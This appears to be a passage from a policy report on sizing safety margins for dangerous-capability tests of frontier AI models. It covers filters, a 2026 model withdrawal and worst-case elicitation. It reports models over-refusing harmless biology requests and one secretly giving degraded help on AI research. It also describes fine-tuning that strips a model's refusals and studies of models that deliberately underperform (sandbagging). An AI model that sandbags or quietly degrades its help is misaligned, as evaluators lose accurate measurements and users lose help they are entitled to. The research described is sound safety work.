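The alert threshold is therefore about 33.5. Of the margin, 13.9 points correct for the typical underestimate, and the other 12.6 are the guard band. The calculation is the same if crossing the alert threshold triggers the full duties instead of a closer assessment, though the acceptable chance of a miss may differ.

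A model that scores exactly 33.5 has a 10% chance of being over the red line. The chance is about 5% at a score of 30 and less than 1% at a score of 20.

A simpler approach is to add the 90th-percentile gain, 25.9 points, to a one-sided 95% allowance for sampling error, 1.64 × 3 = 4.9 points. This gives a margin of about 30.9 and an alert threshold of about 29.1. The result is stricter because it allows for a large gain and an unluckily low score at the same time, which rarely happens if the errors are independent. A developer who meant to accept a 10% chance of a miss would end up accepting about 4%. Simple addition is easier to check and doesn't depend on the errors being independent, but anyone who uses it should know that the margin is more cautious than the 10% target implies.

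Neither figure allows for progress between tests. At the earlier rate of 2 points a month, a six-month wait lowers the first alert threshold from 33.5 to 21.5.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template under which developers behind the frontier would publish two scores for each danger. The first is the best estimate of what a model at the dangerous level would score. The second is a lower score, below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached that level. In the template's example the scores are 60 and 33.5, so outsiders could calculate a margin of 26.5.

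### Choosing the acceptable chance of a miss

The 10% figure depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the model is over the red line, C_over the cost of a false alarm and C_under the cost of a miss. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × C_over on average, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Not acting costs *p* × C_under. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

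If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1%, which widens the margin in the example to 36.8 points and lowers the alert threshold to 23.2.

The rule can also be used to check a margin that has already been chosen. With the same gains and sampling error, the 20-point margin used in earlier examples would leave a 27% chance of a miss. That margin is right only if a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to believe for a biological weapon.

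Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of the rule and warns that people often measure costs from different baselines. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and a dangerous model without them would cause 10 units of harm. If the safeguards prevent all of that harm, a miss is 9 units worse than acting, because acting still costs 1 unit. If they prevent only half, a miss is 4 units worse, and the cut-off rises from 10% to 20%. This weakens the case for those safeguards even though the model is equally dangerous, so a developer should also consider stronger ones.

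False alarms do less harm at an alert threshold, so a developer can use the rule twice, to set a low line for closer assessment and a higher one for the full duties. In the example, those lines could be 23.2 and 33.5.

The harm from a miss also depends on how widely people use the model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a rough index of potential damage that multiplies a model's effective compute by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach. If a limited release cut the harm from a miss from 9 units to 4.5, the cut-off would rise to 18% and the margin would shrink to about 22.9 points. The index makes the assumptions visible but no more accurate, because the scores are judgements.

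The probability in the rule should reflect all the evidence, including what the developer believed before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to model releases. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds of danger are even before testing, the results must reduce those odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. If the developer had good reason to put the initial chance at 10%, a factor of about 11 would be enough. The worked example assumes the developer knew little about the model beforehand, so a developer with strong evidence either way should adjust the result.

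### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the alert threshold when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same. The starting point is 33.5.

| Input | Starting value | Alert threshold if halved | Alert threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per doubling of effective compute | 6 | 45.9 | 7.8 |
| Median gain, with the same relative spread | 5 times | 39.5 | 27.5 |
| 90th-percentile gain, with the same median | 20 times | 38.9 | 27.7 |
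| Acceptable chance of a miss | 10% | 29.9 | 37.8 |
| Standard error | 3 points | 33.9 | 31.8 |

The conversion from compute to points matters most because it scales both the typical gain and the spread, but it is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimated how fast capability rose with training compute in three families of Meta's Llama models. The slopes were 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20, averaging about 0.17. If the 6 points in the example were equally uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.3 to 7.1, and the alert threshold anywhere from 40.6 down to 28.8.

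Measuring gains directly in points avoids this problem, so compute-equivalent gains are useful mainly when the only available evidence comes from other tests.

Sampling error matters least, even if the developer has badly underestimated it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they left out variation from choices such as which AI model grades the answers. Adding questions does not reduce that variation. If the 3-point standard error in the example were too small by the same proportion, the true value would be between 6.4 and 10 points, and the alert threshold would fall to between 31.5 and 28.5.

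Similar questions cause another error. Kaur calculates that if a test has groups of 25 related questions, even a correlation of 0.1 within each group leaves it with only about 29% as much information as it would have if the questions were independent. A developer should correct for this, but it would gain more from better estimates of what its tests miss.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The conversion of 6 points per doubling cannot hold across the whole test. Ho and colleagues model scores as an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 100. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the same shape for gains from reinforcement learning. If 6 points is the slope at the middle of such a curve, a twentyfold gain in effective compute takes a model from about 35 to 60. That is 25 points, close to the 26 that a straight line gives. Near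 the top of the curve, the same gain takes a model only from 87 to 95. If the red line is at 95, a margin of 26 points would be more than three times too wide, and a sampling error of 3 points would hide more than a doubling of effective compute. The developer needs a harder test on which the red line falls near the middle.

Scores near zero have the opposite problem, because a dangerous ability may appear only rarely. Kaur calculates that a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance of producing none in 520. Reducing that chance to 5% would take almost 3,000 independent trials. An attacker who can try thousands of times may therefore find a harmful output that the test was likely to miss.

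The method also assumes that capability rises smoothly. If a dangerous ability can appear without warning, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a model could score 30 on one test and cross the red line on the next, without ever scoring between 33.5 and 60.

There is some evidence that developers can predict certain jumps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method that looks for an early signal in a model's internal workings together with a change in its behaviour. The ability appeared between 1.11 and 1.36 times as far into training as the signal, so after a signal at step 10,000, a developer would expect the ability between steps 11,100 and 13,600. But the developer must already know which ability to look for, and must calibrate the forecast on repeated training runs, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

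General progress can speed up too. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. If the pace rose from 2 points a month to 4, taking three months to detect the change would use up 6 more points of the margin than planned. Their method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations without an acceleration, so it is better suited to triggering an extra test than to resizing the margin automatically.

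The test may also be a poor guide to harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers justify why a given level of capability makes a threat more likely. If experts agree on the right test but disagree about where danger begins, the developer can include their disagreement in the calculation. If their estimates of the red line have a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin grows from 26.5 to 30.2. A wider margin doesn't help if the test measures the wrong skill, because it would not make a biology quiz a better guide to laboratory work.

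The largest gains are the hardest to estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance and that the right amount of elicitation is an open question. The distribution of gains therefore has no natural upper end. Under the lognormal curve in the example, the probability of a gain of 100 times or more is about 0.3%. If the true figure were 2%, a margin designed for a 1% chance of a miss would fail more than twice as often as intended. A 95% chance of seeing a gain in the top 5% requires 59 independent measurements, and the same chance of seeing one in the top 1% requires 299.

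### What formal models add on bias and delay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of a programme of tests that can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm. They arrange the tests by how severe a danger each can detect, and estimate a model's danger from the most severe test that detects something. If the tests have a constant detection rate *k* per unit of danger, the chance that the estimate is more than *d* units too low is

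e^(−*kd*).

The average underestimate settles at about 1/*k*, so doubling the detection rate halves the bias.

This gives the errors a longer tail than the bell curve in the worked example. Suppose the average underestimate is again 13.9 points and there is no sampling error. For a 10% chance of a miss, the formula gives a margin of 32 points, compared with 26 for the bell curve. For a 1% chance, it gives 64 points, compared with 36. If the red line is at 60, no model could pass with a 64-point margin. The choice of curve therefore matters much more when a miss would be catastrophic, which is when developers have the least data to choose between curves.

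Bova and colleagues also calculated how late a developer would detect that a model had crossed the red line. They put the line at 5 on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with danger rising by 1 unit per period. Strong tests detected the crossing after half a period on average. Tests with a quarter of the detection rate took one and a half periods when they detected it, and had just under a 10% chance of missing it completely. When the weaker tests became almost useless above level 6, that chance rose to 40%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why developers need good tests above the red line as well as below it, because later tests can still detect a model that the tests near the line miss.

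A margin helps here by giving the tests more chances to detect the model. In the case with a 40% chance of a complete miss, moving the line from 5 to 4 reduces that chance to about 25%. Making the tests above level 6 as good as those below it would help more, reducing the chance to about 8% without any margin.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a testing budget between dangers near the current level and more severe ones. Tests of current dangers keep the estimate accurate, while tests of severe dangers limit how long a threshold crossing can go unnoticed. Bova and colleagues also expect competition to reduce investment in new tests over time, which would make underestimates grow as models become more dangerous. A margin based on a developer's past errors could then be too small, even if the developer measured those errors correctly.

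## Counting the cost of catching harmless models

A model that scores 44 and could never exceed 52 is harmless under a red line of 60, but a 20-point margin lowers the threshold to 40, so the model crosses it. How serious that mistake is depends on what the developer must do next. The developer may have to run more tests and write a report, filter the model's conversations, limit who can use it, or delay or cancel its release. A wide margin that leads only to more testing can be less of a burden than a narrow one that blocks a release.

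Much of the evidence on these burdens comes from models that their developers consider dangerous without safeguards. Filters and delays hinder legitimate users of a harmless model in the same way, but they prevent no harm.

### What tests and filters cost

Automated testing is fairly cheap. At about $10 per attempt, as in AISI's cyber tests, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. Expert time costs more. Anthropic's red-teamers, people who try to break a model's safeguards, spent over 1,700 hours on one version of its filters, or about $255,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. A frontier company can easily afford both, but they would be a greater burden on a small developer because they do not shrink with its revenue.

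Filters run whenever someone uses the model, so their cost grows with use. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous content, mainly about CBRN weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about 4 in every 1,000. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found the rise in refusals was small enough to be due to chance.

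The next version needed much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design in which a lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%. On a computing bill of $1 billion, the overhead would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. If crossing a line triggers only filters of this kind, most users of a wrongly classified model would hardly notice them.

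Specialists would notice the filters' mistakes more than most users would. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions in a general chemistry test but 26.05% in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as the technology improves. But an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often the filters would wrongly flag a chemist's questions, because most traffic has nothing to do with chemistry.

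A model's own training can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and later announcements concern added filters, whereas *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models themselves refused to handle biological sequences:

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
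| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Haiku raised no false alarms because it refused nothing. Opus refused far fewer harmless sequences than Sonnet, and the difference in how often they refused toxins could be due to chance. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce the burden of over-inclusion by making a safeguard more accurate, without changing the threshold that triggers it.

### Biology and security work under Fable 5

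On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strict filters, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. When Fable's filters detected a risky topic, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the filters covered most requests about biology and chemistry.

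Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Programmers and other users got the model sooner, but the less precise filters mainly hurt biologists. In August the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The change helped most with questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not yet rely on it.

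Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version, shows some of what they were missing. The company had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly 50% of its designs worked in laboratory tests across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory that needs ten working designs would test about 20 instead of 67 to 100. Researchers can still use an Opus model and specialised software, so the filters do not deprive them of all of that improvement.

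Security work also became easier. Fable 5.1's cyber filters intervened about 60% less often per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the public use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them, so the figure overstates how much more accurate the filters became.

Anthropic uses "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that its filters block, whereas the margin discussed so far applies to a model's score. The two affect each other. If filters block fewer harmless requests, putting a harmless model over the line is less disruptive, and a wider capability margin becomes easier to justify. Greater capability can also lead a developer to block more harmless requests. In its system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cyber filters because the model was better at cyber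 tasks.

Vetted access can return some of the lost value. Anthropic's verification programmes let approved security and life-science professionals use models with fewer restrictions in their own field. But vetting takes time. In June the company expected some biomedical researchers to join within weeks, and when it released Fable 5.1 it had enrolled only the first participants in its life-science programme. Mythos 5.1 was also limited to US organisations at first, so a foreign hospital or security team with a good reason to use it had to wait.

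Safeguards that users cannot see are harder on researchers than visible ones, because researchers who don't know about a restriction cannot appeal it or switch to another model. At launch, Fable 5 was to give deliberately less effective help with some work on developing frontier AI, without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison (2026) noted a day later that, after protests, the company had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. A researcher who unknowingly received degraded answers might have published a wrong result about the model, and the traffic figure does not measure that harm.

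### The June 2026 withdrawal

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

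The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials already had reason to worry because Anthropic had warned that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding such flaws.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic had responded. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem and that the controls were meant to make it do so. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specifics about the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

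Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's product was at stake, but the results are specific enough for others to check. They support the claim that this bypass gave attackers little they could not already get, though they do not show that Fable without its safeguards was no more dangerous than Haiku.

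Outside experts worried mostly about the effect on defenders. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, which argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by the next day, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter is good evidence of what practitioners feared, but it does not measure how many attacks succeeded or flaws went unfixed because of the restrictions.

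The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after about 19 days. During that time customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so their loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the best alternative. That difference was probably small for someone drafting emails and larger for a team hunting for security flaws or halfway through a difficult software project.

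Users lost all access for 19 days, and a smaller loss continued after the withdrawal ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The episode is weaker evidence about capability margins, because the government acted on a failed safeguard rather than a test score. But it does show how a very strict standard would work. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, and argued that recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic is right, a rule requiring perfect safeguards for release would block every model, whatever its capabilities.

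When standards are unclear, developers may hold back harmless models that a published rule would have cleared. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers for a time. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks carried by PYMNTS. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both concluded that the nominally voluntary scheme amounted to licensing.

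### Marginal risk, competition and Chinese models

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of tools people already have. If attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding a new one does little to stop them and still deprives everyone else of it.

The argument depends on what the comparison covers, because a model can match Fable 5 on one set of known flaws without matching it on a complete attack with many steps. The baseline model also has to stay available, which makes an open-weight model a more reliable baseline than a hosted one with the same score. Repeated comparisons can gradually raise the accepted level of risk, as they can under the European code's "similarly safe or safer" route, unless the regulator keeps the baseline fixed.

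Even a sound comparison is more useful for placing the red line than for sizing the margin. Suppose the strongest open-weight model can reach 50. A new model that also reaches 50 adds little risk, but the margin is there in case a model that appears to reach 50 can really reach 63, which no public model can yet do. If open-weight models had already passed 60, there would be a strong case for moving the red line itself, at least for that danger.

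Competition gives developers and governments another reason to avoid false alarms. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, argues that US limits on releases and exports threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models abroad. Foreign customers are the most likely to switch, since the June order was aimed at them. If they switch to an open-weight model and run it themselves, they lose the filters and monitoring of a hosted service. A margin that catches harmless American models could therefore increase the use of models with fewer safeguards.

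How much rivals gain depends on the length of the delay. A week of testing takes little away from a lead measured in months, while an indefinite block could erase the lead. Wide release can also help rivals. Anthropic says that competitors use thousands of fake accounts to copy its models' abilities, a practice called distillation, and it added filters against this to Fable 5. Competition is therefore a better argument for short, predictable reviews than for no margin.

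### Open-weight models

Both kinds of mistake are more serious for an open-weight model. If a dangerous model is missed, its release can't be undone, which is why Raman and colleagues recommend a margin especially for these models. But filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they can't protect a downloaded copy, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo refusal training. A harmless model that crosses the line may therefore not be released at all.

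Refusing a release denies universities and small companies open weights, which they use to study how a model works, adapt it to a new language or run it on confidential data. Vetted access to a hosted version would allow some of this work, but researchers who have to examine or change the weights would need much broader access.

An open release can need a smaller or larger margin than a hosted model. In the worked example, a hosted model could score up to 33.5 with a 10% chance of a miss. If later improvements by outsiders double the typical gain from fivefold to tenfold, the cut-off for an open release falls to 27.5 at the same 10% chance. Suppose also that blocking an open release costs 20 times as much as filtering a hosted model. If a miss is 5 times as bad as with a hosted model, the expected-cost rule allows a 31% chance of a miss, and the cut-off rises to about 35. If a miss is 50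 times as bad, the rule allows a chance of about 4%, and the cut-off falls to about 23.

Irreversibility therefore supports a wider margin only if the additional harm from missing a dangerous model outweighs the additional loss from a blocked release. It very probably does for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. This is less clear for a modest gain in finding software flaws, which defenders can also use. Better evidence would help in both cases, and a developer can get some by trying to make the model dangerous before release, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model.

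The objection that Chinese open models are already available is strongest when the American and Chinese models are equivalent. Blocking an American model that adds nothing to what Kimi K2.7 can do would hurt American researchers and barely slow an attacker. The objection is much weaker once a model has a dangerous ability that no downloadable model has, because releasing it would make that ability permanently available for the first time.

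### More models over the line

A fixed margin catches more models as the field advances. Suppose there are ten developers, each one month behind the next, every developer's score rises by 2 points a month, and the leader has just reached the cut-off of 40. Five months later, six of the ten models score 40 or more, and after ten months all of them do.

The rule is right to catch most of those models. If better elicitation could add 14 points to each model's score, any model that scores 46 or more could reach the red line at 60. On that assumption, three of the six models caught after five months are harmless, as are only two of the ten caught after ten months. Each developer's models are wrongly caught for about three months. As models steadily improve, the number of dangerous models caught grows faster than the number of harmless ones.

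The developers who are caught change over time. The first are large companies with safety teams, but later ones may be start-ups or universities that cannot easily pay for the same tests and filters. By then the capability may also have become widely available, or defenders may have adapted to it. These are reasons to review the red line at set intervals, but not to narrow the margin, because the tests have not become more accurate.

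Tiered duties reduce the burden of catching harmless models and keep the early warning. A rule can impose light duties far below the red line and add heavier ones closer to it. The table applies the worked example to a case in which a miss causes a loss of 99 units.

| Duty | Cost if the model is harmless | Acceptable chance of a miss | Applies from a score of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer testing and a report | 1 unit | 1% | 23.2 |
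| Filters and monitoring | 11 units | 10% | 33.5 |
| No general release | 33 units | 25% | 39.4 |

Under these rules, a harmless model that scores 30 only has to go through more tests. If there were a single line at 23.2 that blocked release, the public would not get the model at all. The calculation uses invented costs and assumes that each duty would prevent all of the harm. If attackers can get around the filters, the line for blocking release should be lower.

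Companies already use tiers in some form, such as OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and Google's tracked levels. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but short of the next tier for chemical and biological weapons, so it kept the same safeguards. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them. Under such a scale, the Amazon finding might have led to a deadline for a better filter while the model stayed online.

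Tiers help open-weight developers less, because they have no server on which to apply the middle tier. They can create that tier by offering the model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights later, if months of outside use reveal no dangerous gain. The delay still hinders researchers somewhat, but it gives the developer a chance to find its mistake while it can still withdraw the model.

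## Choosing between a fixed margin and worst-case testing

A fixed margin allows for capability that a developer's tests miss, and it stays the same however hard the testers worked. The developer can instead try to miss less by using worst-case elicitation, in which testers make the model as capable as an adversary could and then compare its score directly with the red line.

A fixed margin and worst-case testing can give different results. If the red line is 60 and the margin is 20, the limit on an ordinary test is 40. A model that scores 42 on that test and 50 in worst-case testing fails the fixed margin, even though it stays below the red line. The fixed margin would also pass a model that scores 38 on the ordinary test but 63 in the worst case, which is over the line. Worst-case testing classifies both models correctly, provided that 50 and 63 are the highest scores an adversary could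 achieve.

### Whose effort testers have to match

The European code calls for demanding tests as well as a margin. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says that developers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk. The methods it lists include fine-tuning, better scaffolding and tools, and more computation per answer. Appendix 3.4 says testers should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

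How hard this standard is to meet depends on what attackers can do to the model. Testers of a hosted model have an advantage because they can fine-tune it freely and most attackers cannot. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage ends if someone steals the weights, and that publishing the weights gives attackers essentially the same access as testers.

The developer of an open-weight model also has to consider people who modify the model and share it with others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version, which an ordinary user can then download and run. Testers therefore have to match the most capable group likely to modify and share the model, even if the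 feared attacker is a novice.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI ran a detailed test of this kind before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

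They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, where it could use a terminal and common attack tools.

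The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold, and those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. If a rule had set the red line at 20% with a margin of 15 points, the released model would have passed, but anyone who removed its refusals would have had a model above the red line. A margin is a poor way to allow for refusals, because a refusal doesn't show how much the model knows.

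The fine-tuned model did less well on other biology tests. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and lower on the rest. In separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that no model reached the median expert score of 42% at correcting errors in published laboratory protocols.

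Any improvement from the cybersecurity training on professional-level challenges was small enough to be due to chance, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several actions, added no more than 4 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues think the gains were small because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

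This is some of the best public evidence on how much a model can gain from further reinforcement learning. It suggests that if a developer has already trained a model thoroughly, outsiders may gain little from more training of the same kind. But the researchers used fairly simple scaffolds and small datasets that included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, though one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

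OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold. The researchers also judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models. That comparison was cautious because they did not fine-tune the other models, which could only have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

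The adversary's assumed budget was also large. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so a budget in the millions could rival the cost of the original training. Anthropic's former 1% rule would have required testers to allow for only about $42,000 of extra work.

### What the critics said

METR (2025) reviewed an early draft of the method under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including adding more training data on faulty protocols and another test of the same skill. METR judged that OpenAI had fully implemented five of its six most urgent recommendations.

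OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the High threshold. The company told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or its reasoning. This is a serious weakness, because a worst-case score has to be compared with a threshold. Outsiders could see that the model was roughly level with o3 in biology, but not how far either model was from High. METR noted that o3 was close to that threshold and had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests.

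The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR to consider what would happen if a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model extensively and published the new weights.

*Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, objects that developers alone decide whether to release open-weight models, with no shared standard. It reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusal training removed appeared after the model's release. OpenAI was therefore right to test the model without refusals, but outsiders still had to trust its judgement about the result.

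### Proposals from 2026

The closest counterpart from 2026 is the framework by Tse and colleagues, which the safety organisation Concordia AI developed with the Chinese AI company Z.AI. It sets out a procedure rather than a new experiment. It treats worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. It also recommends a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but doesn't specify how much lower.

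Using both a fixed margin and worst-case testing could count the same danger twice. If the ordinary score is 40 and fine-tuning raises it to 55, a developer that compares 55 with the red line should not also lower the line by 15 points to allow for fine-tuning. Other reasons can still justify a lower line. For example, according to the framework, the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users, and many more people can modify it.

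Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which gave outsiders a chance to find missed capabilities before the weights were public. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for analysis of malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. It cites a study in which removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that knowledge than safeguards added after training did. Worst-case testing would reward a developer for such a safeguard because the model would score lower even after fine-tuning, whereas a fixed margin would give no credit for making the score harder to raise. However,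 OpenAI halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss and found no clear effect on its biology scores.

### Testing the testers with hidden abilities

Nobody knows an ordinary model's maximum capability, so we can't tell what share of it a test has found. Researchers can estimate that share by hiding a known ability in a model and measuring how much of it testers recover.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the models' full performance without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, finding faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

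Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long answers, though the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered performance in others too. Performance came close to the level the model reached with the password on every task except finding faults in code.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level, however many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise correct answers but no examples. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism but did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

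Later experiments used models that were harder to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways to unlock password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose internal activity also changes when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), that study recommended fine-tuning. Prompting also worked in some cases, but only fine-tuning recovered hidden programming ability, and adjusting the model's internal activity failed.

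Le and colleagues found a way to make such internal adjustments work. On eleven password-locked models, their method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and normal performance on multiple-choice questions. On three models from the earlier study, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on circuit-broken models.

These recovery rates probably overstate how well the method would work in a real test. It needs a sample of the model's internal activity when the model is performing properly, and the researchers used the password to get one. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that a tester who already knew the password would not need elicitation.

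Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested a setup closer to a real audit. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed, and a second team of auditors had to identify which ones. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly when they could not train the models, and two when they could. But fine-tuning on one correct example from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes raised the scores of normal models too, which made it harder to tell which ones had been underperforming.

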